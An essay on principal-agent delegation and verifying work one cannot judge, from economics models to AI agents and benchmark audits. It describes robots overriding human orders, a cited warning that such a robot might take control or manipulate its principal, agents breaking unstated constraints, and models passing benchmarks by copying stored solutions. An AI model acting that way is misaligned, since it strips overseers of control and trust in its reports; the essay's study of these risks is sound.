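Suppose the museum owner needs a cooling unit, and the right size for her building is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the engineer can find the right size, by surveying the building. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between the size she gets and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The engineer always prefers a unit that is larger than the right size by an amount *b*, perhaps because owners of oversized units rarely complain.

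If the principal decides without the agent, she should choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets him decide, every unit is too large by *b*, and her loss is *b*². Delegation is therefore better when *b* is below about 0.29.

She could also ask for his advice and make the decision herself, an arrangement the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. The engineer can't credibly report the exact size, because if she believed him, he would add *b* to it. When *b* is 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right size is above or below 0.3. She then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.65 if he says above and 0.15 if he says below. If the right size is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.65 when the right size is larger than 0.3 and 0.15 when it is smaller, so he has no reason to lie. Her average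 loss is 0.031, compared with 0.010 if she lets him decide.

Bengt Holmström, who pioneered the study of delegation, asked which actions a principal should allow an agent to take. Here the owner does best to let the engineer choose any unit up to size 1 − *b*, which reduces her loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Engineer's bias *b* | She decides alone | She decides after his advice | He decides | He decides, up to 1 − *b* |
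|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When he has full discretion, her loss depends only on his bias. If the right size could be anywhere from 0 to 2, her loss from deciding alone would be four times as large, but her loss from delegating would still be *b*². In this model the engineer's bias limits the quality she gets and her own knowledge does not, which contradicts the claim that the specification caps quality. She still has to know roughly how biased he is, and he has to know the right size.

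Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal would rather delegate a decision than ask the agent for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who expects a veto has a reason to propose what she will accept instead of what he knows to be best.

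Her power to overrule the engineer could also discourage him from doing the survey. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent makes less effort to inform himself if the principal has both the right and the knowledge to intervene. The principal may therefore get better work by staying uninformed, because the agent can then rely on her not to interfere.

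### A robot that treats orders as evidence

The engineer departs from what the owner wants because he prefers something else. An agent that shares her aims might instead disobey her because she has given the wrong order.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can obey or disobey. Both want the same result, but only the human knows what makes a result good. She gives order *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/β), where *Q*(*a*) is the value of carrying it out and β measures how prone she is to error. She almost always gives the best order when β is close to zero, and chooses nearly at random when it is very large.

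A robot that always obeys a person can do only as well as her orders. It could instead treat her orders as evidence of what she values and choose the best action according to its estimate of those values. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of this evidence never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does better unless she always gives the best order, in which case the two behave identically.

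For example, suppose the owner tells an assistant each morning which of two climate settings to use in the storeroom. The same setting is right every day, and she chooses it four days out of five on average, with each mistake independent of the others. An assistant who always obeys uses the right setting 80 percent of the time. An assistant who knows nothing about climate control but follows the majority of her last five orders, including today's, uses it 94 percent of the time.

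The more often the human is wrong, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her. But her mistakes also make it harder to learn what she values, so the gain comes more slowly. Milli and colleagues saw both effects in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the human.

This advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong idea of what she might care about. In the simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Suppose the assistant thinks the owner cares only about temperature and energy costs. She orders a setting because it is quieter, though it uses more energy and keeps the temperature no steadier. Neither concern would justify the order, so he treats it as a mistake and overrides her.

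Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features did much better. They obeyed more often than they needed to, but still outperformed the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose that the robot check its model by obeying the first ten orders and working out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with the right features would almost always have obeyed. If the robot finds that it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should continue to obey.

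The theorem helps a principal who knows what she values but makes random mistakes. The owner who forgot about humidity makes a systematic one. She will never order humidity control, so the assistant cannot discover the omission by studying more of her orders.

### Preferences and mistakes look the same

The assistant who follows the majority assumes that the owner is usually right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that he can't learn this from her behaviour. If she orders the dry setting four days out of five, she may want it dry and make a mistake one day in five, or she may want it humid and make a mistake four days in five. Both explanations predict the same orders, so more orders won't help him choose between them.

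Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns that into actions and contains all her biases. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. An AI system that could predict exactly how she would act in every situation still could not infer from this what she wanted. Whatever the system did, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible case under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

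When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find that preferring the simplest explanation leads to the wrong ones. Given a program that predicts the principal's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to add that she wants exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing at all. A realistic explanation is longer because it must also describe her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any realistic explanation can also be changed into one that is about as simple, in which she wants the exact opposite and always plans to get the opposite of what she wants.

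Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex, citing how much people disagree about what is rational and how often attempts to define it have failed.

People still routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Milli and colleagues make one such assumption, that a person is always more likely to give a better order than a worse one. This is enough to recover what the person wants, but it is false for people with systematic biases. Other researchers have assumed particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated the strength of those biases together with the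 person's preferences.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She might want his money and think her cards are better, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. If she were a computer program, reading the code could show which was true, but only to someone who knew what its variables referred to. Someone examining a human brain would face the same problem.

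Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a danger in the argument for disobedient robots. If a robot serves an irrational person best by overruling her, it may serve her even better by taking control away from her. A robot that is uncertain about her preferences may also expect to gain by manipulating her into acting as if she wanted something easier to provide.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

People who work for others don't have to infer everything from the behaviour of one client. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a person hired to do the same job. If somebody later puts a vase in the way, the robot will knock it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. The person will walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and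 she would probably feel guilty.

Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms, and both sides can roughly predict what courts or custom will add to the contract. A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't work as well. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, breaking the vase may be right, but if the patients consider the vase sacred, they might prefer to wait. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore don't propose programming a fixed list of norms into AI systems.

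Implied terms can contain knowledge that the principal doesn't have. If engineers who build stores for paintings normally control the humidity, a court might hold the museum's engineer to that standard, even though the owner had never heard of it. But she would have to discover that he had not met it, and then prove it.

### Promises that no court can enforce

Some agreements work even though nobody could prove a breach. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005) tested this in *Fairness and Contract Design*, with students in Munich playing principals and agents for real money. Each agent chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 to the principal, and the agent's cost rose from 0 at level 1 to 20 at level 10. The students played ten rounds, each with a different anonymous partner, so nobody could build a reputation.

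A principal could offer an incentive contract, which set a wage, a required effort level and a fine of up to 13 for doing less. This contract required her to pay 10 for verification of the agent's effort, which worked only a third of the time. The expected fine was therefore at most 13/3, or about 4.3, enough to make a selfish agent choose level 4 but no higher. She could instead offer a bonus contract, with a wage and a promise to pay extra for good work. She saw the agent's effort before deciding whether to pay the bonus, and nothing forced her to pay it.

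If everyone were selfish, no principal would pay a bonus, and agents who expected this would choose level 1. But most principals offered bonus contracts, and these did much better.

| | Incentive contract | Bonus contract |
|---|---|---|
| Number offered | 28 | 202 |
| Agent's usual average effort | Between 2 and 3 | Above 5 |
| Principal's average profit | −9 | 27 |
| Agent's average payoff | 14.4 | 17.8 |

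Bonuses rose by about 2.9 for each extra level of effort, which made it worthwhile for even a selfish agent to work fairly hard. But in 21 percent of cases where the agent had done more than the minimum, the principal broke the promise and paid no bonus.

The comparison is slightly biased against incentive contracts, because 23 of the 28 demanded more effort than the fine could enforce. But even well-designed incentive contracts earned principals only 8.6 on average in a separate set of sessions without bonuses. In those sessions, principals who instead offered a generous wage and simply asked for hard work in return lost 2.4 on average. So giving agents discretion wasn't enough to get good work from them, but it helped when principals could judge the work and then reward it.

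Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, ran a similar experiment with two tasks, where an enforceable contract could cover only one. Almost all agents who received a fixed rate for the measurable task neglected the other, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. When principals offered a voluntary bonus instead, agents worked hard at both tasks, and many principals rewarded them for it.

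These results show that an incomplete contract can produce better work than a more detailed one, even between strangers who will never meet again. But the principals in the first experiment knew exactly how much effort the agent had made. The museum owner has only a thermometer, so if she promised her engineer a bonus for protecting the paintings, she wouldn't know whether he had earned it.

### How often AI agents ask

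An agent that is unsure what the principal wants can also ask her. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents do this when their instructions have gaps. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting permissions for a directory, and wrote seven versions of each. One version had complete instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions were either unclear or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five language models and four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and the information it receives), for a total of 20,160 runs.

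A run succeeded if the agent completed the task as originally intended without breaking any of the original constraints, including those missing from its instructions. When the instructions had gaps, agents asked for information or permission in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent with the fourth, NullClaw. The study counted requests, so it doesn't show how often an agent noticed a gap but guessed instead of asking.

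Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the instructions were complete. The last column of the table gives the estimated gain as a share of the success lost because of the gap.

| Gap in the instructions | Success rate | Estimated rate with answers | Share of the loss recovered |
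|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context unclear | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Constraints unclear | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

Questions helped most when the goal was missing, probably because an agent that doesn't know what to produce will almost certainly notice. They helped least when constraints were missing. In those cases, agents completed 77.5 percent of tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every completed run broke an unstated constraint. An agent can finish such a task without having a reason to ask. Similarly, the museum's engineer could install a cooling system without running into any problem that would lead him to mention humidity.

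Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that would violate the constraints, and a careful human who didn't know the rules might also have used them. The agents also had only five minutes per run. The zero in the table therefore doesn't show that agents always break unstated rules in ordinary work. But it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the agent to ask, because it won't ask about gaps it doesn't notice.

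More capable models were not necessarily better at handling gaps in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but when something was unclear or missing, Sol came fourth on average and Luna came last. DeepSeek's V4 Flash came first, with 24.8 percent compared with Sol's 17.0 percent.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model, so developers may be able to increase the rate without building a better model. The questions also need to be useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes work on improving agents' questions about unclear software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users. An agent that asked about every detail would hand back much of the specification work that the user had hoped to delegate.

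### Questions the principal cannot answer

Huang and colleagues' estimates assume that the user can supply all the missing information. This information existed because the researchers had written complete instructions and then removed parts of them, but many real principals have never had it. If users could answer only half of the agents' questions about a missing goal, and the questions they could answer were no more useful than the rest, the estimated gain would fall from 24 percentage points to 12.

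If the engineer asks the museum owner what humidity she wants, she won't know, but she will learn that humidity matters. She could then consult a conservator, or tell the engineer to follow the usual practice for paintings. But if she is embarrassed to admit that she doesn't know, she might say "as dry as possible", which would damage some of the paintings. In that case, the engineer would have turned an omitted requirement into a design flaw by asking, and he would have done better to recommend a range and explain why.

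Other questions concern her own preferences, such as how much risk to a painting she would accept so that more visitors could see it. The engineer can't look up the answer, and she may not have decided. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions. If her answer depends on how the engineer asks, he has some influence over the preference he is trying to discover, even if he doesn't intend to.

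Sometimes neither of them knows. The owner may want a new kind of synthetic paint to keep its colour for eighty years when nobody has studied it for more than ten. The engineer could test samples under harsher conditions, or build a system that her successors can adjust when they learn more.

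## Accepting work that the principal cannot fully judge

Suppose a chemist offers to make the museum owner a synthetic paint that will keep its colour for eighty years. She can't wait that long to judge it, so she puts each sample under strong lamps for a month and accepts the first one that doesn't fade. But a paint can pass this test and still fade after thirty years of daylight.

### What a pass is worth

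If a share *p* of the chemist's samples is good, good samples always pass, and bad samples pass with probability *f*, then the share of accepted samples that are good is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one paint sample in five is good, and her test passes every good sample and one in ten bad ones. Out of 100 samples, 20 good ones and 8 bad ones pass, so a paint she accepts has a 71 percent chance of being good (20 out of 28). Testing more samples doesn't improve this. It only raises the chance that at least one passes, from 28 percent with one sample to 96 percent with ten.

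A better chemist makes more good samples, but his bad ones may also be harder to detect. For example, he might know which additives protect a paint from test lamps without knowing what preserves it for decades.

| Chemist | Good samples | Bad samples that pass | Accepted samples that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 10% | 71% |
| Stronger | 60% | 10% | 94% |
| Stronger, with convincing errors | 60% | 50% | 75% |
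| Stronger, with very convincing errors | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Stronger, with no test at all | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The owner's test limits how far she can trust the paint she accepts, and that limit depends on how convincing the chemist's bad samples are. If the stronger chemist's bad samples pass six times as often as the weaker one's, the paint she accepts from him is no more reliable than what she accepted from the weaker chemist. But even an owner who can't judge paint at all gets a good sample from the stronger chemist 60 percent of the time.

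A second test helps if it catches errors the first one misses. If one bad sample in ten passes each test, and the tests are independent, one bad sample in a hundred passes both, and 96 percent of the weaker chemist's accepted paints are good. Running the lamps for another month would help much less, since most of the bad paints that passed the first time would probably pass again.

### Trying again until something passes

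In 2024 some AI researchers hoped that weaker language models could match stronger ones by resampling, which means attempting a task repeatedly until an answer passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's original tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Each model made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval task and 50 at each MBPP task.

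Among programs that passed the original tests, a smaller share were correct when they came from weaker models. For several models, this share was so low that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but the original tests contained only whole numbers, so they did not detect the error.

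Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less real understanding of the tasks. But the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's incorrect programs pass equally often, because a weaker model produces fewer correct programs. So the result doesn't show that weaker models make more convincing errors.

Repeated attempts can also make accepted work less reliable if some tasks are harder than others. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so most of the remaining tasks are hard, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on those. The table applies Stroebl and colleagues' model, using their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. They estimated that 58 percent of tasks are easy, that Llama is right in 87 percent of attempts on easy tasks and 13 percent on hard ones, and that a quarter of wrong programs pass.

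| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the task is easy | Correct program | Wrong program that passes | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

With unlimited attempts, the model would produce an accepted program for every task. The share of tasks with a correct program would rise from 56 to 72 percent, but the share with an undetected wrong program would rise from 11 to 28 percent. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does ten times that much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

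The experiments gave similar results. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as four times as harmful as a correct one was useful, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. When they counted wrong programs as less harmful, some models could usefully make many more attempts, because their errors increased more slowly. The researchers couldn't explain this difference.

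The tasks were simple and the models are now old, but the ceiling applies wherever bad work can pass. It disappears only if *f* is zero, as with a mathematical proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof.

### When good work fails

Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program. Suppose instead that tests reject one good program in ten and accept one bad program in ten. If an agent is right 20 percent of the time, the tests will reject 74 of its programs out of 100, and only 2 of those will be good. If it is right 90 percent of the time, they will reject 18, and 9 of those will be good. As agents improve, good programs make up a larger share of the ones the tests reject.

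This is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software issues that METR used in its study of mergeable code. OpenAI created it in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove the faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and the company concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both.

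In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked whether two others had been fixed. Another 5.1 percent had other flaws. Tests of the first kind contain a design flaw that, unlike the museum owner's demand about the machinery, was hidden from the agent, so the agent couldn't object to it.

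The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If they were impossible to pass and all the others were sound, a perfect agent would score 84 percent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, so there was little room for real improvement. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that was missing from the problem description but available to the model through its training on public code.

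OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated these tasks, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall.

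The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The model with the top score passed 587 tasks, but only 531 of the benchmark's tasks were sound by the first count, and 482 by the engineers' count. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of these passes may have been undeserved, because some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Models may also have passed by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

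OpenAI ran both audits itself, on benchmarks that people use to compare its models with its competitors'. The 59.4 percent figure covers only problems that o3 often failed, so it can't be applied to the rest of SWE-bench Verified. Choosing problems this way also makes it easy to miss tests that accept bad work, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed. In the second audit, the engineers saw only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they could not have found flaws in the other 445.

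### Customers who never find out

A software team that looks closely enough can discover that a test was wrong, but someone who pays for a car repair may never find out that they were cheated. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for such purchases. Credence goods differ from clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and from wine, which she can judge by drinking it.

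Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways an expert can cheat. He can provide a cheap treatment when the customer needs an expensive one (undertreatment), provide an expensive one when a cheap one would do (overtreatment), or charge for work he hasn't done (overcharging). They cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. This fits the claim that ignorant customers get worse service, though doctors might also be healthier or less willing to have surgery.

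The kind of cheating that is profitable depends on what the customer can observe. Suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic 20 and he charges 50 for it, while a major repair costs him 60 and he charges 80. A working car is worth 100 to the customer. Under liability, the mechanic must get the car working. Under verifiability, the customer can see which repair he did, perhaps by asking for the old parts, but not whether she needed it. A mechanic who cares only about money would then behave as follows.

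| Protection | Car needs a minor repair | Car needs a major repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | Minor repair, charges 80 | Minor repair, charges 80, car still broken |
| Liability | Minor repair, charges 80 | Major repair, charges 80 |
| Verifiability | Minor repair, charges 50 | Minor repair, charges 50, car still broken |
| Both | Minor repair, charges 50 | Major repair, charges 80 |

Under liability, every car gets the right repair, though some customers pay too much. Verifiability fails at these prices because the mechanic makes 30 on a minor repair but only 20 on a major one. If he charged 90 for a major repair, he would make 30 on either and have no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers who understood this could insist on such prices.

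Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, in theory, sellers will choose honest prices of their own accord if customers are alike, it is much cheaper for the expert who made the diagnosis to do the repair as well, and there is either liability or verifiability.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this prediction with 936 participants playing sellers and customers. Each seller set two prices, and customers decided whether to buy without knowing which quality they needed. The seller then learned what the customer needed and chose what to provide and what to charge. They compared 16 versions of this market, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition.

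Liability made the market much more efficient, but verifiability had at most a minor effect, contrary to the theory. Reputation made little difference, as predicted. Competition lowered prices and maximized trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because the quality sellers provided was often too low.

Verifiability works only if sellers choose prices that make honesty profitable and customers recognize prices that don't. With liability, a customer only needs to know that the seller has to solve her problem. This is encouraging for ignorant principals, since a customer who knows nothing about cars can still get the right repair.

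But liability was perfect in the experiment, because the rules prevented sellers from providing too little. In practice, someone has to establish that the work has failed before liability can be enforced. Dulleck and colleagues also assumed that customers could tell whether their problem had been solved, whereas the owner would have to wait decades to see whether her paint faded, and the chemist could then blame the lighting in her gallery. The weak result for reputation may not apply everywhere, because customers in the experiment could recognise a seller they had dealt with before but never learned how he had treated anyone else.

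### Setting a bar without choosing the design

The principal can also give the agent no instructions about the design and refuse work below a certain standard. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) measures how much she loses this way when the agent's preferences differ from hers. For example, a regulator may let two companies look for an acceptable way to structure their merger, expecting them to propose the one that suits them best.

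In the main model, an agent examines a known number of candidates, each with one random value for the principal and another for the agent. He proposes one, and she sees only that one. Ideally, she would see them all and choose her favourite. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can always set a minimum value for accepting a proposal that gives her, on average, at least half the value of that favourite, however much the agent's preferences differ from hers.

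The proof uses a result about gambling. A gambler sees a series of random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. If he takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold, he can expect at least half as much as a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance, whatever order they come in. The agent's candidates correspond to the prizes, arranged from his most preferred to his least. He proposes the first one above the principal's threshold, which is the one the gambler would take.

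To see why the share is a half, suppose she sets the bar at a value θ that her favourite candidate has an even chance of exceeding. (Ties need slightly more care.) Half the time, some candidate clears the bar and she gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 on average. If a candidate is worth more than θ, she also gets the excess whenever no other candidate clears the bar, since the agent then has nothing else to propose. For each candidate, the chance that no other clears the bar is at least a half. On average, then, she gets at least half the sum of θ and all the candidates' expected excesses, and her favourite can't be worth more than that sum on average.

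Suppose an engineer examines ten climate systems for a museum owner, and the value of each to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The best of the ten is worth 9.1 on average. In the worst case, he always proposes the system worth least to her among those she would accept.

| Owner's bar | Chance that a system clears it | Average worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.9 |
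| 8 | 89% | 7.8 |
| 9.33 | 50% | 4.8 |

The proof's bar of 9.33 gives the principal slightly more than half of 9.1. A lower bar would give her much more in this example, because half is only the general guarantee. If her values and the agent's are independent and vary continuously, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent. If she can also see how good a proposal is for the agent, the guarantee approaches 74.5 percent as the number of candidates grows. She should then set a higher bar for proposals that he likes a lot.

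The owner never has to know how any of these systems works, which is strong evidence against the claim that the specification caps quality. She is guaranteed half of a value that rises when a more capable engineer finds better systems. But she needs a good idea of how valuable the systems are likely to be and how many the engineer will examine. She must also be willing to refuse a system worth 7.9 when her minimum is 8, because the engineer will look for the lowest value she would really accept.

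Search costs can remove the guarantee. Suppose the engineer pays 1 to examine each system, each has a one in ten chance of clearing the principal's bar, and he earns 8 if she accepts one. Examining a system earns him 0.8 on average, less than the 1 it costs, so he doesn't start. If she paid half the cost, he would keep looking until he found one she would accept.

*Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) shows that when the principal and the agent both bear the search costs, the principal cannot in general secure a fixed share. The share she can secure may fall towards zero as the number of options grows. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee of a half still holds if each option is worth either a known value or nothing. She can also secure a fixed share if she decides in advance how to divide the cost of examining each option.

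Both studies assume that the principal knows what a proposal is worth to her once she sees it. Bechtel and colleagues also assume that the agent can't misrepresent the proposal, which they think is reasonable when the principal can easily verify results. The owner can easily verify a cooling system's results if she only wants a steady temperature, but she can't do the same for the paint.

If she can judge paint only by her lamps, the chemist can buy similar lamps and test his samples before showing her any. Suppose he prefers cheap paints that will fade within thirty years, and each has a one in ten chance of surviving the lamps. If he tries twenty of them, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. This raises *f* in the formula from 0.1 to almost 0.9, even though her test hasn't changed, and trying more paints would raise it further. Her test still guarantees that the paint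 resists lamps, but not that it will last thirty years.

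## Checking by proof and by debate

The chemist could beat the museum owner's lamp test because he knew it in advance and could try paints until one passed. For some tasks, a principal can choose her test at random after the agent has delivered the work, so practice doesn't help him. She can then catch almost every error with a small fraction of the effort the work took. But she has to be able to state exactly what a correct result is.

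### A check that is cheaper than the work

Suppose a client pays a computing firm to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. By the usual method, each of the million entries in the product takes 1,000 multiplications, so the whole job takes a billion. The firm returns a matrix *C* and claims that it equals *AB*. The client could check this by repeating the calculation, but then she would be doing the work she paid the firm to do.

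The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that takes less computation. The client tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* is correct, the two always match. Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, so each check takes about 3 million.

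For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the firm returns 51 instead of 50.

| List *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

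Half of the lists reveal the error, and at least half do for a wrong table of any size. If *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*, switching the *j*th number of any list between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides of the comparison, so they can't match both before and after the switch. A wrong table therefore passes one check at most half the time. Twenty checks with fresh coin tosses take about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong table passes all of them with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

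That bound holds however clever the firm is. The share of bad work that passes, *f* in the formula for the reliability of accepted work, therefore stays below one in a million. Even if only one in five of the firm's answers were right, at most about four in a million of the answers the client accepted would be wrong. She has to keep the coin tosses secret until she has *C*, because a firm that knew all twenty lists could construct a wrong table that passed.

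### Questioning a prover

Freivalds' check needs only the firm's answer. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the checker also asks questions. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and whom she doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small probability of convincing her of a false one.

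One such proof concerns a sum with far too many terms to add up. Suppose a polynomial has 100 variables, none raised to more than the third power, and the prover claims to know the sum *S* of its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. The verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open, which is a short polynomial *g*(*x*), and checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *S*. She then picks a random number *s* and asks the prover to show that *g*(*s*) is the correct sum when the first variable equals *s*. They repeat this for the other variables until every variable has a value, and she can then check the prover's last claim by evaluating the original polynomial once.

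If *S* is wrong, the true *g* would fail her first check, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree three have the same value at three points at most. Her random number will almost certainly miss those points, so the prover will have another false claim to defend in the next round. If she does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime of about a trillion, his chance of escaping detection is at most about 300 in a trillion.

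Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE by extending a method of this kind by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes. The theorem means that a weak verifier can check a strong prover's answer to any problem in PSPACE, and to no others.

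This is strong evidence that a principal can get better work than she could do herself. But the theorem covers only problems that can be stated exactly, and it assumes that the prover can find the answer.

### When the two sides share no language

A client might be able to check answers without knowing how to ask for them. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal semantic communication I*, ask whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They described the aim in an earlier draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), as gaining "some computational wisdom" from the other player.

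The user is a computer with limited time, and the server is a far more powerful one that would help anyone who addressed it in the right way. The user tries every short program as a possible interpreter, starting with the shortest. Each interpreter turns the user's questions into messages and the server's replies into answers. The user requires an interactive proof of every answer and moves on to the next interpreter if the proof fails. A wrong interpreter wastes time but almost never leads the user to accept a false answer.

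The search can be very slow. If the first interpreter that works is 20 bits long, she may have to try about a million programs, and each further bit doubles the number. Without a proof, she also can't tell a good interpreter from a bad one, so in this model the server can help her only with problems whose answers she can verify.

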